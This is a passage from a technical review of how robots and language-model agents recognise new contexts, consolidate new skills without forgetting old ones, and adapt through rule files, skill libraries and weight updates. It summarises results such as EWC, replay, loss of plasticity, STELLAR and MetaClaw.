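Switching too readily causes a different problem, called chattering, in which control jumps back and forth between modules. A robot that changes gait several times a second may fall even if both gaits would have worked. Doya and colleagues reduce chattering by giving the recogniser a memory. They raise each module's previous responsibility to a power m between 0 and 1 and use the result as that module's prior for the next step. In the hunting task, they set m to 0.8.

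If the dry-floor model has had the earlier error of 0.5 for a while, and the oil model 2.0, a single reading with the errors reversed still leaves the dry-floor model with more than 99% of the responsibility. Without memory, its share would drop to 13%. But if the floor really has become oily, the oil model needs four readings to take the lead instead of one, so the setting that prevents chattering also delays the switch.

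False alarms can do lasting harm if each one creates a new model. After a few months, an agent might have a dozen near-copies of its dry-floor model, each trained on a fraction of the data. *Reinforcement Learning In Presence Of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* addresses this with a prior that favours staying in the current context and a procedure that finds and removes spurious contexts. Storing the remaining models so that they don't damage one another is a separate problem.

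Sometimes waiting for more observations does not help, because two contexts look the same until the agent acts. A full crate and an empty one may look identical until the robot lifts them. If every model predicts the same observation, their fits cancel out and the responsibilities stay at their priors. Other cues can help. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* gives the example of a person judging an object's weight from its size and texture before lifting it, but these cues do not show whether a sealed crate is full.

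An agent's caution can keep it from collecting the data that would show the caution is unnecessary. Nagabandi and colleagues point out that a robot's model influences its actions, and so determines what data it receives next. If the model wrongly predicts that the floor is slippery, the robot will take gentle steps, which may produce the same sensor readings on dry concrete as on oil. The error could then go uncorrected all day.

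To find out, the robot would have to probe, meaning take an action for which the models predict different results, such as pushing harder with one foot to see whether it slides. If a gentle push separates the two predictions by one standard deviation of noise, the robot needs about 11 pushes on average to move from even odds to 200 to 1. A push that separates them by three standard deviations needs only one or two repetitions, but it is also more likely to make the robot fall, and the most informative test of an oily floor may be an actual slip.

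### When the most likely context is the wrong one to act on

Even a well-calibrated recogniser can lead to bad decisions if the agent considers only the most probable context. Suppose that a cautious gait adds one minute to a delivery and always prevents a fall, while the normal gait always causes a fall on oil, and a fall takes 200 minutes to repair. The robot should walk cautiously whenever the chance of oil is above 1 in 200. If the recogniser is 97% sure that the floor is dry, the remaining 3% chance of oil is six times that limit, so the robot should walk cautiously even though the floor is very probably dry.

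In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) build this kind of judgement into SOLA, a framework for agents that start their own learning after deployment. They distinguish between absolute novelty, something the agent has never met, and contextual novelty, something familiar in an unlikely place, such as a deer in a crowded city street. To detect absolute novelty, the agent measures how far a thing is from every known class and treats it as new if even the smallest distance passes a threshold. This avoids the error on the gravel because the agent never divides the distances by their total.

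After detecting something new, a SOLA agent determines whether it is relevant to its task. A self-driving car can ignore a strange object in a shop window but not one on the road. The agent then describes the novelty using concepts it has already learned, such as whether the object is moving and how fast. It uses this description to choose a response, assessing the risk of each option. If it can't describe the object, it falls back on a low-risk default, which for the car is slowing down or stopping.

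An agent's default response to a new situation needs as much thought as the detector, since stopping may be safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. The agent also has to predict what is relevant, and it can be wrong. For example, it may ignore a ball in a shop doorway that then rolls into the road, followed by a child.

Liu and colleagues describe several ways for an agent to learn a response to a new situation. In their example, a car meets a black patch on the road and asks its passenger, who says that it is tar. The car could also copy the car in front or apply what it learned in a similar place. Trial and error is the hardest option because actions on a real road can't be undone. One bad experience could also distort later behaviour. A car that has crossed shiny black surfaces safely many times, then slips once, might give that slip too much weight and slow down at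 every dark patch afterwards. These driving cases are illustrations, and the system they built to demonstrate SOLA is a chatbot that turns typed requests into software commands, where most mistakes are easier to reverse. A language-model agent has a similar recognition problem when it chooses which skill file to load, and the consequences depend on what the skill can do.

### A robot that compares new activities with old ones

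In *Cognitive Agentic AI* (2025), Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues tested novelty detection on ARI, a humanoid social robot that watches what a person is doing and makes a suitable remark. The robot had learned 14 activities, such as drinking and cleaning, and nobody told it during the test whether an activity was familiar.

One AI model describes the camera image in words, and another reduces the description to keywords. The system scores how well the keywords match those stored for each activity. If the score is above 90%, it treats the activity as known. If the score is between 60% and 89%, it treats the activity as new but similar, uses the response from the closest match, and updates its policy and its store of keywords. When someone used a tissue, for instance, the robot classed this as a new activity similar to cleaning.

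Ghamati and colleagues report that the robot's adaptation accuracy was 80% in a 30-minute session with people and 89% in simulation with recorded videos. They also found that related words sometimes caused false matches. In their list of keywords for drinking, "stairs" appears 1,200 times and "cup" only 600, so the recogniser may also have made errors because it learned partly where people in the training videos were drinking.

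Activities that score below 60% are the most unlike anything the robot knows, and Ghamati and colleagues leave them to future work. The test therefore shows that the robot can often extend a known response to a related activity, but not that it can cope with an entirely unfamiliar one.

A robot that matches a new situation to a similar known one can also miss an important difference between them. When a person lay down, the robot classed the activity as new but similar to sitting down, and responded accordingly. Ghamati and colleagues count this as a success, which it was in their test. In a home, however, a person lying on the floor might have collapsed, and a friendly remark about sitting down would be the wrong response.

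## Keeping what was learned without overwriting the rest

Once the delivery robot has detected that gravel is unlike the floors it knows, it has to learn to walk on it. It should still be able to walk on gravel next week, without getting worse on concrete or oil. Consolidating the new skill takes several steps, and most of them can damage something that already worked.

### How a gait for gravel becomes permanent

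The robot's first crossing of the gravel depends on fast adaptation. When its feet sink and slide, it updates its estimate of the ground, slows down and lifts its feet higher. To keep this adjustment, it has to record its sensor readings, its motor commands and what happened next. If each delivery included ten seconds of gravel, the robot would need 180 deliveries to collect the 30 minutes of motion that Dai and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

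Next, the developers (or the robot's own software) train a module on the recordings. Starting from a copy of the gait that coped best on gravel should take less data and lead to fewer falls than starting from an untrained network, because the copy can already walk. Working on a copy also leaves the original intact, but the copy starts with all the original's flaws.

The recogniser then has to learn when to select the new gait. In a system like Doya and colleagues', the gravel module's own prediction model determines this. If the recogniser is a single network, it has to learn an extra label for gravel, and that training changes the weights it uses to recognise oil.

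After a year the robot might have dozens of gaits, some nearly identical. If the gaits for gravel and wood chips give almost the same motor commands on recordings from both surfaces, the developers can delete one. If the gaits differ a little more, the developers can train a single module to replace both, imitating each gait on its own surface. Averaging the weights of the two networks is quicker but riskier, because networks with very different weights can produce similar gaits, and the averaged network may not produce a working gait at all. Developers can also delete gaits that the robot never uses, although a gait for ice may be worth keeping even after ten months without ice.

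### Penalising changes to important weights

If the robot has only one network for every surface, training on gravel will change weights that it needs on concrete and oil. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, makes the important weights harder to move. It adds a penalty to the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = N(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

N is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after training on the old tasks. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate Fᵢ, EWC runs the network on old data, measures how sharply its output probabilities change when each weight moves slightly, and averages the squares of these slopes. This average is called the Fisher information.

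Suppose two weights start at 0, and training on gravel alone would move each to 1. If λ is 1 and the new task's error for each weight is ½(θ − 1)², the weight settles at 1/(1 + F), where F is its importance to the old gaits. A weight with an F of 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with an F of 0.25 moves to 0.8. The network therefore learns to walk on gravel mostly by changing weights that matter little to the old gaits.

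EWC keeps no old recordings and doesn't slow the robot down when it walks, but it stores two extra numbers for every weight, the weight's importance and its old value. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, rates the storage overhead of this family of methods as low and the training overhead as medium.

The importance estimate describes the network near its old weights, so it becomes less accurate the more training changes them. It also treats each weight separately, so it may miss harm that comes only from changing two weights together. As the robot learns more surfaces, fewer unimportant weights remain, and its developers have to choose whether it learns the next surface poorly or forgets an earlier one.

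### Freezing old parts and adding new ones

Progressive networks, a design from 2016, never change old weights. For each new task, the designers freeze the existing network and add another, called a column, beside it. The new column receives the sensor readings and the internal signals of every frozen column. For example, if the dry-floor column has learned to detect a slipping foot, the gravel column can use that signal without having to learn to detect slips again.

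Low-rank adapters save space by sharing one frozen network. For each new context, training produces a small correction to the network's weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. Training adjusts only the r(d + k) numbers in B and A. In a language model, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

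The saving is smaller for a small network but still matters as the library grows. For example, a walking policy with 50 sensor inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 12 motor outputs has 81,408 weights, excluding biases. A rank-4 adapter for all three weight matrices has 4,344. The table gives the total number of weights, with the original policy serving the first context.

| Contexts | Separate policy for each | Progressive network | Shared policy with adapters |
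|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81,000 | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 | 814,000 | 3.9 million | 121,000 |
| 100 | 8.1 million | 348 million | 511,000 |

The total size of separate policies grows in proportion to the number of contexts, but the progressive network grows with the square of that number because every new column needs connections from all the earlier ones. The network also takes more computing time. To walk on the hundredth surface, the robot would have to run all 100 columns at every step, whereas with separate policies or adapters it would run only one policy.

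Freezing a module stops it from forgetting, but also from improving. Suppose the robot learns a better way to recover from a stumble while training on gravel. It would help on oil too, but the robot can't add it to the frozen oil gait. Researchers call it backward transfer when new learning helps an earlier task, and forward transfer when earlier learning helps a new one. Progressive networks allow only forward transfer, and completely separate modules allow neither. Chen and colleagues also describe weaker transfer between tasks as a drawback of isolating them.

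Isolation also doesn't protect the parts that modules share. If training on gravel changes the recogniser so that it labels oil as gravel, the robot will fall on oil even though its oil gait is unchanged. Testing that gait alone would not reveal the problem. Adapters are also vulnerable because each one is a correction to a particular set of shared weights. If the developers later update the shared network, the existing adapters will no longer match it. Shared parts therefore need other protection, such as EWC or further training on old data.

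### Replaying or distilling old behaviour

In replay, the agent keeps a sample of its old experience and mixes it with the new data during training, so that any change that harms an old ability raises the loss. The loss is the error on the new task plus β times the error on the stored examples.

Distillation uses the old network's outputs as the target instead:

L(θ) = N(θ) + β × average over x of ‖f*(x) − f(x)‖²

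Here x is an old input, f* is a saved copy of the network from before the update, and f is the network in training. For a walking robot, the term being squared is the difference between the two networks' motor commands. The developers don't need to know the right command for each input, because they use the old network's command as the target. But if the old network made the robot lean too far to the left, distillation will preserve the lean.

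Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting, according to Chen and colleagues, but it needs the most storage, and it raises unresolved privacy problems when the agent has to keep raw data. A delivery robot's recordings, for example, might show the inside of customers' homes.

Recent comparisons mostly favour replay over unprotected updating. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested detectors that learn to spot unusual data, such as intrusions on a computer network. With no protection, the forgetting score reached 46.7 for one type of detector and 39.9 for another. Replay usually reduced forgetting substantially. Using a separate expert for each task brought it to zero or nearly zero, because the design prevents later training from changing earlier experts.

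Replay can also preserve earlier learning in an agent that people maintain using production feedback. *ESCROW* (2026) describes such a system for business workflows and tests it on four successive batches of 210 cases. When the maintenance process discarded old cases after each round, the agent's success rate on them fell from 0.857 to 0.7. When the process kept them to guide revisions and test candidates, the rate stayed near 0.84. The agent learned about as much from new cases either way. The test used recorded cases, so the agent's behaviour could not affect which cases came next.

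The average success rate can understate the damage an update does. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examines updates to learned planners, the networks that choose a self-driving car's path. In its main experiment, an update to one planner changed the outcome in 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it was learning. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the average success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. An improvement at one junction would not help an owner whose car had begun to fail at a different, familiar one.

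The usual measure of forgetting would also have missed most of the harm, because it starts from the score just after the update, when most of the loss had already occurred. By that measure, the planner's driving score fell by 0.007, too little to distinguish from no change. Compared with the original planner, the score was 0.135 lower. Replay was among the methods with the least forgetting in tests of another planner, but the starting point for measuring forgetting matters for any method.

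### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network can remember its old tasks and still become unable to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long series of simple image tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others, then moved on to a new pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

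The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. Dohare and colleagues averaged the main results over 30 runs and found the same pattern across many network designs and training settings.

In another test, a larger network learned five new classes of image at a time until it had 100. It also kept training on the old classes, which separated loss of plasticity from forgetting. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

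A simulated four-legged robot fared much worse. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and the robot had to relearn how to walk each time. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Its performance also collapsed when friction stayed constant, after rising for about 3 million steps. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

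Many units in these networks had become dormant, or almost never active, and the rest had become more alike. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists dead units, growing weights and a loss of variety in the network's internal signals as separate mechanisms that don't always occur together. It also describes primacy bias, in which a network trains too often on its earliest experience because that has been in the replay store longest. Replay can therefore help an agent remember its first weeks of work while weakening what it learns later.

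Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation. Ordinary training starts with small random weights, and this variety disappears over time. Their method keeps restoring a little of it by resetting the least useful units. It tracks each unit's usefulness, u, with a running average:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and w stands for the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. To reset a unit, the method gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no immediate effect on the network. The method then doesn't reset that unit again for a set number of updates, to give it time to become useful. In the 100-class test, the method replaced about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates.

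With this method, the network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch, and the simulated robot kept adapting to new friction with little or no loss of plasticity. Simpler methods that pull every weight towards zero, with or without adding small random changes, also helped. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse.

*Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) proposes resetting only part of the network in reinforcement learning, and *Sustaining Plasticity via Learnable Wavelet Activations in Continual Learning* (2026) changes the function each unit applies to its inputs.

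Resetting units may erase old skills. The average in the formula mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit that matters only on ice would look useless by midsummer, and the method could reset it. Dohare and colleagues' tests measured the ability to learn, so they don't show how much an agent would forget this way. An agent would probably need replay or frozen modules as well.

Loss of plasticity may also matter less for a robot with many modules. Dohare and colleagues note that it may not occur at all over a small number of tasks, and a new gait that starts with fresh weights has no training history. The recogniser is more exposed because it may keep training for years. A gait that developers copy from a chain of earlier copies is also more exposed, because each copy would include the dormant units of the one before.

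### The STELLAR driving system

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which funded Context+Skill, began in 2018 and produced some of the most extensive tests of complete lifelong-learning systems. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the five systems that teams built for the programme and the shared measures DARPA used to assess them. All five worked in simulators, on tasks ranging from searching a house to playing StarCraft.

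STELLAR, the driving system from HRL Laboratories in California, combined 11 components, including Context+Skill, a penalty on changes to important weights, and a model that generated synthetic experience for replay. Pilly (2022) claims in the project's final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)*, that it performed about 25% better, with 7.5 times the learning efficiency and 3.5 times the forward transfer.

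These figures come from the CARLA driving simulator. STELLAR learned six tasks in random order, without any label identifying the current task. It drove a car in the correct lane at midday, a motorcycle in the correct lane at dusk and a motorcycle in the opposite lane at night, each in clear weather and in rain. In every task, it drove straight ahead to a destination in the same small town, with 20 other vehicles and no pedestrians. STELLAR trained on each task for 46,080 steps, about 38 minutes of driving, and the researchers tested it on all six tasks before and after each block of training. They repeated the whole sequence 30 times.

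The STELLAR report compares the system with single-task experts, which had the same architecture and starting point but each learned one task until performance levelled off. The detailed results show that the three headline figures are margins over DARPA's targets, although the report's summary reads as if they were gains over these experts.

| Measure | What it compares | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
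| Relative performance | Learning curve against the expert's | 2.37 | 1.9 |
| Sample efficiency | Experience needed to reach top performance, against the expert's | 18.17 | 2.4 |
| Forward transfer | Performance on a task before and after learning a different one first | 11.62 | 3 |
| Backward transfer | Performance on an earlier task before and after learning a new one | 1.06 | 2 |
| Performance maintenance | Change on earlier tasks over the whole sequence | −1.92 | 6 |

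In the first four rows, a value above 1 is a gain, so 2.37 means that STELLAR did more than twice as well as the experts on that measure. In the last row, a value below zero means forgetting. Earlier tasks helped STELLAR learn new ones quickly, but it missed both targets for performance on earlier tasks after learning new ones, which matter most for keeping old skills.

The large ratios need some caution because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. One of the project's earlier tests produced a forward transfer of 383. Sample efficiency also varied widely, with a reported spread of 19.08 around an average of 18.17.

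A final round of tests in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles, gives a better idea of what the lifelong-learning components contributed. Pilly compared a reduced version of STELLAR with a baseline without them, over 100 sequences of 18 task variants. Both beat the single-task experts, with relative performance scores of 2.47 for STELLAR and 2.31 for the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When training on each task came in three shorter blocks, the baseline scored higher, at 2.86 against STELLAR's 2.20. A high relative performance score is therefore weak evidence that the lifelong-learning components work.

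In the first of these tests, STELLAR lost far less of what it had learned than the baseline did, scoring −9.39 on performance maintenance compared with the baseline's −33.51. Both scores were well below the target of 6.

Tests with individual components switched on or off show how much performance depends on tuning. In the driving simulator, removing the penalty on changes to important weights raised backward transfer from 1.15 to 1.85 without significantly increasing forgetting. In MiniGrid, removing the same penalty lowered performance maintenance from −5.18 to −40.98. Pilly suggests that the penalty can be too strong as well as too weak, and concludes that developers have to tune it within the complete system. Replaying ten times as much generated experience in the driving tests seemed to make forgetting worse, possibly because generated experience preserves old skills less well than real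 recordings.

Adding Context+Skill and one other component to the MiniGrid version improved performance maintenance from −8.96 to −6.55 and sample efficiency from 17.3 to 20.8. Pilly added both at once, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from Context+Skill.

The MiniGrid tests also included a rule for when to consolidate. In the driving tests, STELLAR had protected whatever it learned in each block, even what it had learned badly. In MiniGrid, it consolidated a block only if its performance had passed a minimum for that task. In these tests, it forgot less when training came in short, repeated blocks than when it came all at once. Pilly thinks the new rule was responsible, though the report includes no separate test of this. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it protected its gravel gait after one clumsy crossing, because the penalty would make the gait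 harder to improve later.

### Data from factories and vehicles

Some evidence from outside simulators comes from maintenance, where models predict faults or repairs as machines age and factories change their processes. The Munich research centre MCML describes ReCL, a method tested on standard image collections, a public industrial dataset and sensor data from a high-volume production line at the engineering company Bosch. ReCL uses replay without storing old data. Training tends to push a network towards a state from which ReCL can reconstruct some of the training examples, which it then mixes with the new data. Not storing the old data would save space on a factory computer, but the reconstructions suggest that deleting the original recordings may not remove private information from an agent.

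Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) used the more conventional approach of replaying selected old data in a pipeline for industrial sensors. In a project on forecasting industrial energy loads, the German computing centre HKHLR reports 260 experiments in which continual learning predicted more accurately over time than both a model that never changed after training and a model retrained on new data alone. The comparison with the retrained model is more useful because it suggests that keeping old knowledge helped with new predictions.

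Even simple updating can make a large difference when conditions have changed. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) trained a model on vehicle repair records from 2013 to 2020, then fine-tuned it on four months of data from 2021. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy in predicting repair times for the following four months from 19.55% to 34.08%. The researchers used a low learning rate to preserve what the model had already learned, but these figures don't measure how much it retained.

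A different system at Bosch stores its lessons outside the model. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) reports on a chatbot that answers maintenance questions from a knowledge graph, a structured store of past faults and repairs. It ran on an active production line for eight months and gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. The true error rate could be higher, because users may not have noticed every mistake. From this feedback, the plant's IT staff can see which machines lack records and add the missing data without retraining a network.

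All of these systems make predictions or answer questions, and people decide what to do with the results, so none of them is an autonomous agent. A wrong forecast of a factory's energy use doesn't change how much energy the factory uses unless someone acts on it, so the next day's data can still correct the model. A robot's errors, by contrast, can change the data it learns from.

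## How language-model agents adapt through memory, skills, tools and weights

Language-model agents act on what they learn, and they can often learn without training. An agent that ruins a file because it made no backup can write itself a rule to make one, then read that rule before the next job. A common format for such lessons is the skill, a file of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached.

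### A skill library as a modular controller

A skill library has the same parts as the delivery robot's set of gaits. Each skill is a module, and the retriever, which picks skills to suit the task, is the context recogniser. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, describe an agent of this kind with a formula that amounts to:

a ∼ π(θ, τ, Retrieve(S, τ))

The agent's action a depends on the model's weights θ, the task τ and the skills that the retriever selects from the library S. The retriever converts the task and every skill into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the few skills whose embeddings are closest to the task's. A library of tools or low-rank adapters can be described the same way, except that the agent runs the retrieved tool as a program or adds the retrieved adapter to the model's weights.

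The robot's recogniser compares predictions with sensor readings, but the retriever often has only the wording of the request, which is weaker evidence. If two departments both ask for "the monthly report" but use different date formats, the retriever may return the same skill for both. A retriever that always returns its five closest matches will do so even when none of them is relevant, which is the same problem the robot has on gravel.

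### Interference from skills the agent isn't using

Adding a gait for gravel does not change the robot's gait for oil, and the robot can run either one alone. An agent's skills are less independent because a single language model reads them all. In Anthropic's Agent Skills format, the agent sees the name and description of every installed skill during every task, and opens a skill's full file only if it judges the skill relevant.

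Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested what happens as the list of installed skills grows. They gave agents 82 automatically checked tasks, each with a few relevant skills, and then added irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. The table gives averages for three open-weight models. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills the agent opened while working | Needed skills it picked when that was its only job | Tasks it solved |
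|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 88.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 73.9% | 38.6% |

The agents seldom opened a wrong skill, but the share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6% once there were 1,000 irrelevant skills.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues took ten of the tasks and replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the 1,000 irrelevant skills with placeholder text of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so most of the interference came from the descriptions rather than the length of the list. Telling the agents to consider their skills before starting work, with the original descriptions left in, raised the share only to 44.6%.

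A growing library can thus cause a kind of forgetting even though every old file is intact. One remedy is to make recognition a separate step, as in a modular controller. A language model first picks up to five skills, and the agent then sees only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this brought the share of solved tasks back to 51.6%. The extra step typically took 19 seconds, and the agent couldn't open a skill that the first step had left out, even if it found halfway through the task that it needed it.

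Other measurements differ on how large a skill library can grow before performance drops. *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of skill libraries, reports a test called Single-Agent-Skills, in which selection accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. *Skill-Use* (2026) found a visible drop between one skill and ten, then little change up to 30. In *SkillOps* (2026), task success stayed roughly level between 200 and 2,000 skills for most of the methods compared, though one lost about four percentage points per thousand skills.

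These results are easier to reconcile if an agent can get much worse at choosing skills but only slightly worse at finishing tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in a smaller test by Liu and colleagues. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of needed skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its task success fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A strong model can often work out the information in a skill file without opening it. It can't work out a company rule that exists only in that file, and an operator who watches only the success rate might not notice that the agent has stopped reading such rules.

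An agent that writes its own skills may have more trouble than these tests suggest. Liu and colleagues made sure no irrelevant skill duplicated a needed one, but an agent that learns from similar jobs will tend to write similar skills.

### Writing a rule after a failure

MetaClaw is a system for personal agents that changes both the library and the weights. After a failed task, a separate language model reads the record of what happened and writes a short rule, which the agent can use from the next task onward. The update to the library is:

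Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ E(Sₙ, Dₙ)

Here Sₙ is the current library, Dₙ the records of failed tasks, and E the model that turns them into new rules.

In one case, the system learned on the second day of a simulated job that the agent should save a backup before changing any file. On day 19, the agent had to mark two items on a project board as done. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 saved a copy first and got full marks when it had the rule. Without it, the model overwrote the file and scored zero because the automatic checker found no backup. Over the whole day, its accuracy was 62.1% with learned rules and 43.9% without them.

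Xia and colleagues call this fast adaptation because it needs no training. But the rule survives a restart, so it is already a lasting change, unlike a robot's temporary estimate of its load.

The update adds rules but never removes or merges them, so retrieval gets a little harder with every failure. It also doesn't test new rules on held-out tasks before they take effect. A backup rule is probably harmless, but a rule that suited one folder could be wrong for the next.

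### Training the weights while the user is away

MetaClaw's other, slower form of learning trains a low-rank adapter by reinforcement learning, using another model's scores of the agent's work. Installing the new weights briefly interrupts the agent, so a scheduler waits until the user is likely to be away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar. Training pauses when the user returns.

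MetaClaw labels each training record with the version of the rule library in use at the time, and discards the older records when the library changes. Suppose the agent fails because it made no backup, and a new rule then fixes the problem. Training on the old failure would penalise the model for a mistake that the agent, with its new rule, no longer makes. However, an agent that fails often will keep producing rules and discarding its training data, so training could come latest for the agents that need it most.

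Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, split into a 30-day part and a 14-day part. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required the agent to produce a file that passed every automatic check. The table gives the results for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model that, without adaptation, did much worse than GPT-5.2.

| Version of the agent | Accuracy, 30-day part | Correct files, 30-day part | Accuracy, 14-day part | Correct files, 14-day part |
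|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Rules only | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Rules and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Rules alone raised accuracy by at most 32% in relative terms, from 21.4% to 28.3%. They helped GPT-5.2 less, raising its accuracy from 41.1% to 44.0% in the 30-day part. Xia and colleagues write that rules alone left both models' rate of correct files unchanged in that part, but in their results GPT-5.2's rate rose from 14.7% to 17.1%.

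Rules gave Kimi-K2.5 instructions but did not make it carry them out reliably. In one task, it had to add a log entry with four fields. A learned rule specified how to write the time, but the model still left out the list of changes. After training, it filled in all four fields.

Accuracy fell late in the 30-day part for every version of both models. It was often above 50% in the first ten days and mostly below 30% in the last six. The questions get harder by design, so this doesn't mean the agents were getting worse. But the adapted agents also lost their lead over the unadapted ones, even though they had more experience to draw on by then, so what they had learned was little help with the hardest questions.

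The 14-day results look more favourable to lasting learning. Kimi-K2.5, with rules and training, produced about 9% of files correctly on the first four days, 55–64% on days 9 and 10, and all of them on days 12 and 14. These tasks depend heavily on recurring conventions, such as how to write dates, so practice on one day helps on the next. In the 30-day part, training slightly lowered the model's multiple-choice score as it got better at producing files. The results don't show whether it could still do the earlier days' tasks at the end.

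### Revising only part of a robot's program

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a system in which a language model writes and revises the program that runs a robot. The model first works through a task step by step, then turns what succeeded into code, while its weights stay frozen. On a real robot arm, the first success at opening an air fryer, putting in a banana and closing the drawer took 72 minutes of computation, not counting the arm's movements. A later run of the finished program took 18 seconds.

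RAX has a version of each part that Context+Skill lacked. When the program meets a situation it can't handle, it stops and returns control to the language model. This is a form of novelty detection, though the program can detect only the problems it checks for. RAX consolidates a success by compiling it into code, and stores each skill in a repository with the conditions under which it applies. A skill enters the repository only after it has worked without supervision, which serves as a basic acceptance test.

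One of the arm's tasks was to find a cube after someone had hidden it under one of four cups and shuffled the cups. The operator then changed the procedure by dropping the cube into an upright cup before turning the cup over. The program couldn't find a cup covering the cube, so it stopped without moving the arm. The language model added code to detect a cube inside an upright cup and tested it on sensor recordings from both the old and new procedures. It didn't change the code for tracking the cups. When the operator replaced the cube with a red wedge, the model kept only 20 of the program's 41 functions.

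The arm had also learned to wipe a stain with a wet cloth. To make it use paper towels, the language model kept the wiping program and wrote new code for pulling out sheets and throwing them away. The arm removed the stain in both wet trials, but it needed supervised scripts to clear up leftover sheets.

Both programs changed in the same session in which the arm learned the original task, so they provide little evidence about adaptation weeks later. A wheeled robot provides better evidence because it reused skills from separate sessions. After learning to move a chair, stack cups, carry a bucket and pick up a box, it combined these skills to tidy a room. Adapting the bucket and box skills to the room required changing about 25 of more than 1,200 lines of code. After two failed attempts, the chair skill needed a larger revision, which included gripping the chair 4 cm deeper.

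Huang and colleagues also ran a larger test in simulation, moving objects from the positions in which the programs had learned to handle them. The original programs succeeded 76.0% of the time, and the revised programs succeeded 84.4% of the time after at most five practice episodes with the new layouts.

### Models that edit their own weights

In MetaClaw, the surrounding software selects what the model trains on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives the model part of that task. Its system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. It then trains a low-rank adapter on that list and answers questions without seeing the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones. Accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the model trained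 on the passage alone. However, scores on earlier passages declined as the edits accumulated, a familiar problem known as forgetting.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model adapt itself without any training. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and let it read and change its own weights. It could write code and run itself up to 20 times in a session, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked all the usual training methods. In the stricter of two procedures, the software also tested the finished edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not use during the session. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

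It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. For the three edits it submitted, the table compares the percentage-point gain on the practice check with the gain on 490 new problems.

| Session | Gain on the practice check | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The best edit raised accuracy on the new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the gain in session 1 could easily be due to chance. The practice check would have been a poor guide to which edit to keep, because it gave the best and worst edits the same score and session 2 a much higher one. One possible reason is that the final test allowed answers four times as long as the practice check did.

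The edit from session 8 added 0.5 to one kind of setting in 48 of the model's layers. According to the explanation the model generated, this makes the layers retain earlier text for less time, which keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. That drop is slightly larger than the gain in accuracy, so the edit may mostly have helped the model finish answers it could already work out, without teaching it any new mathematics.

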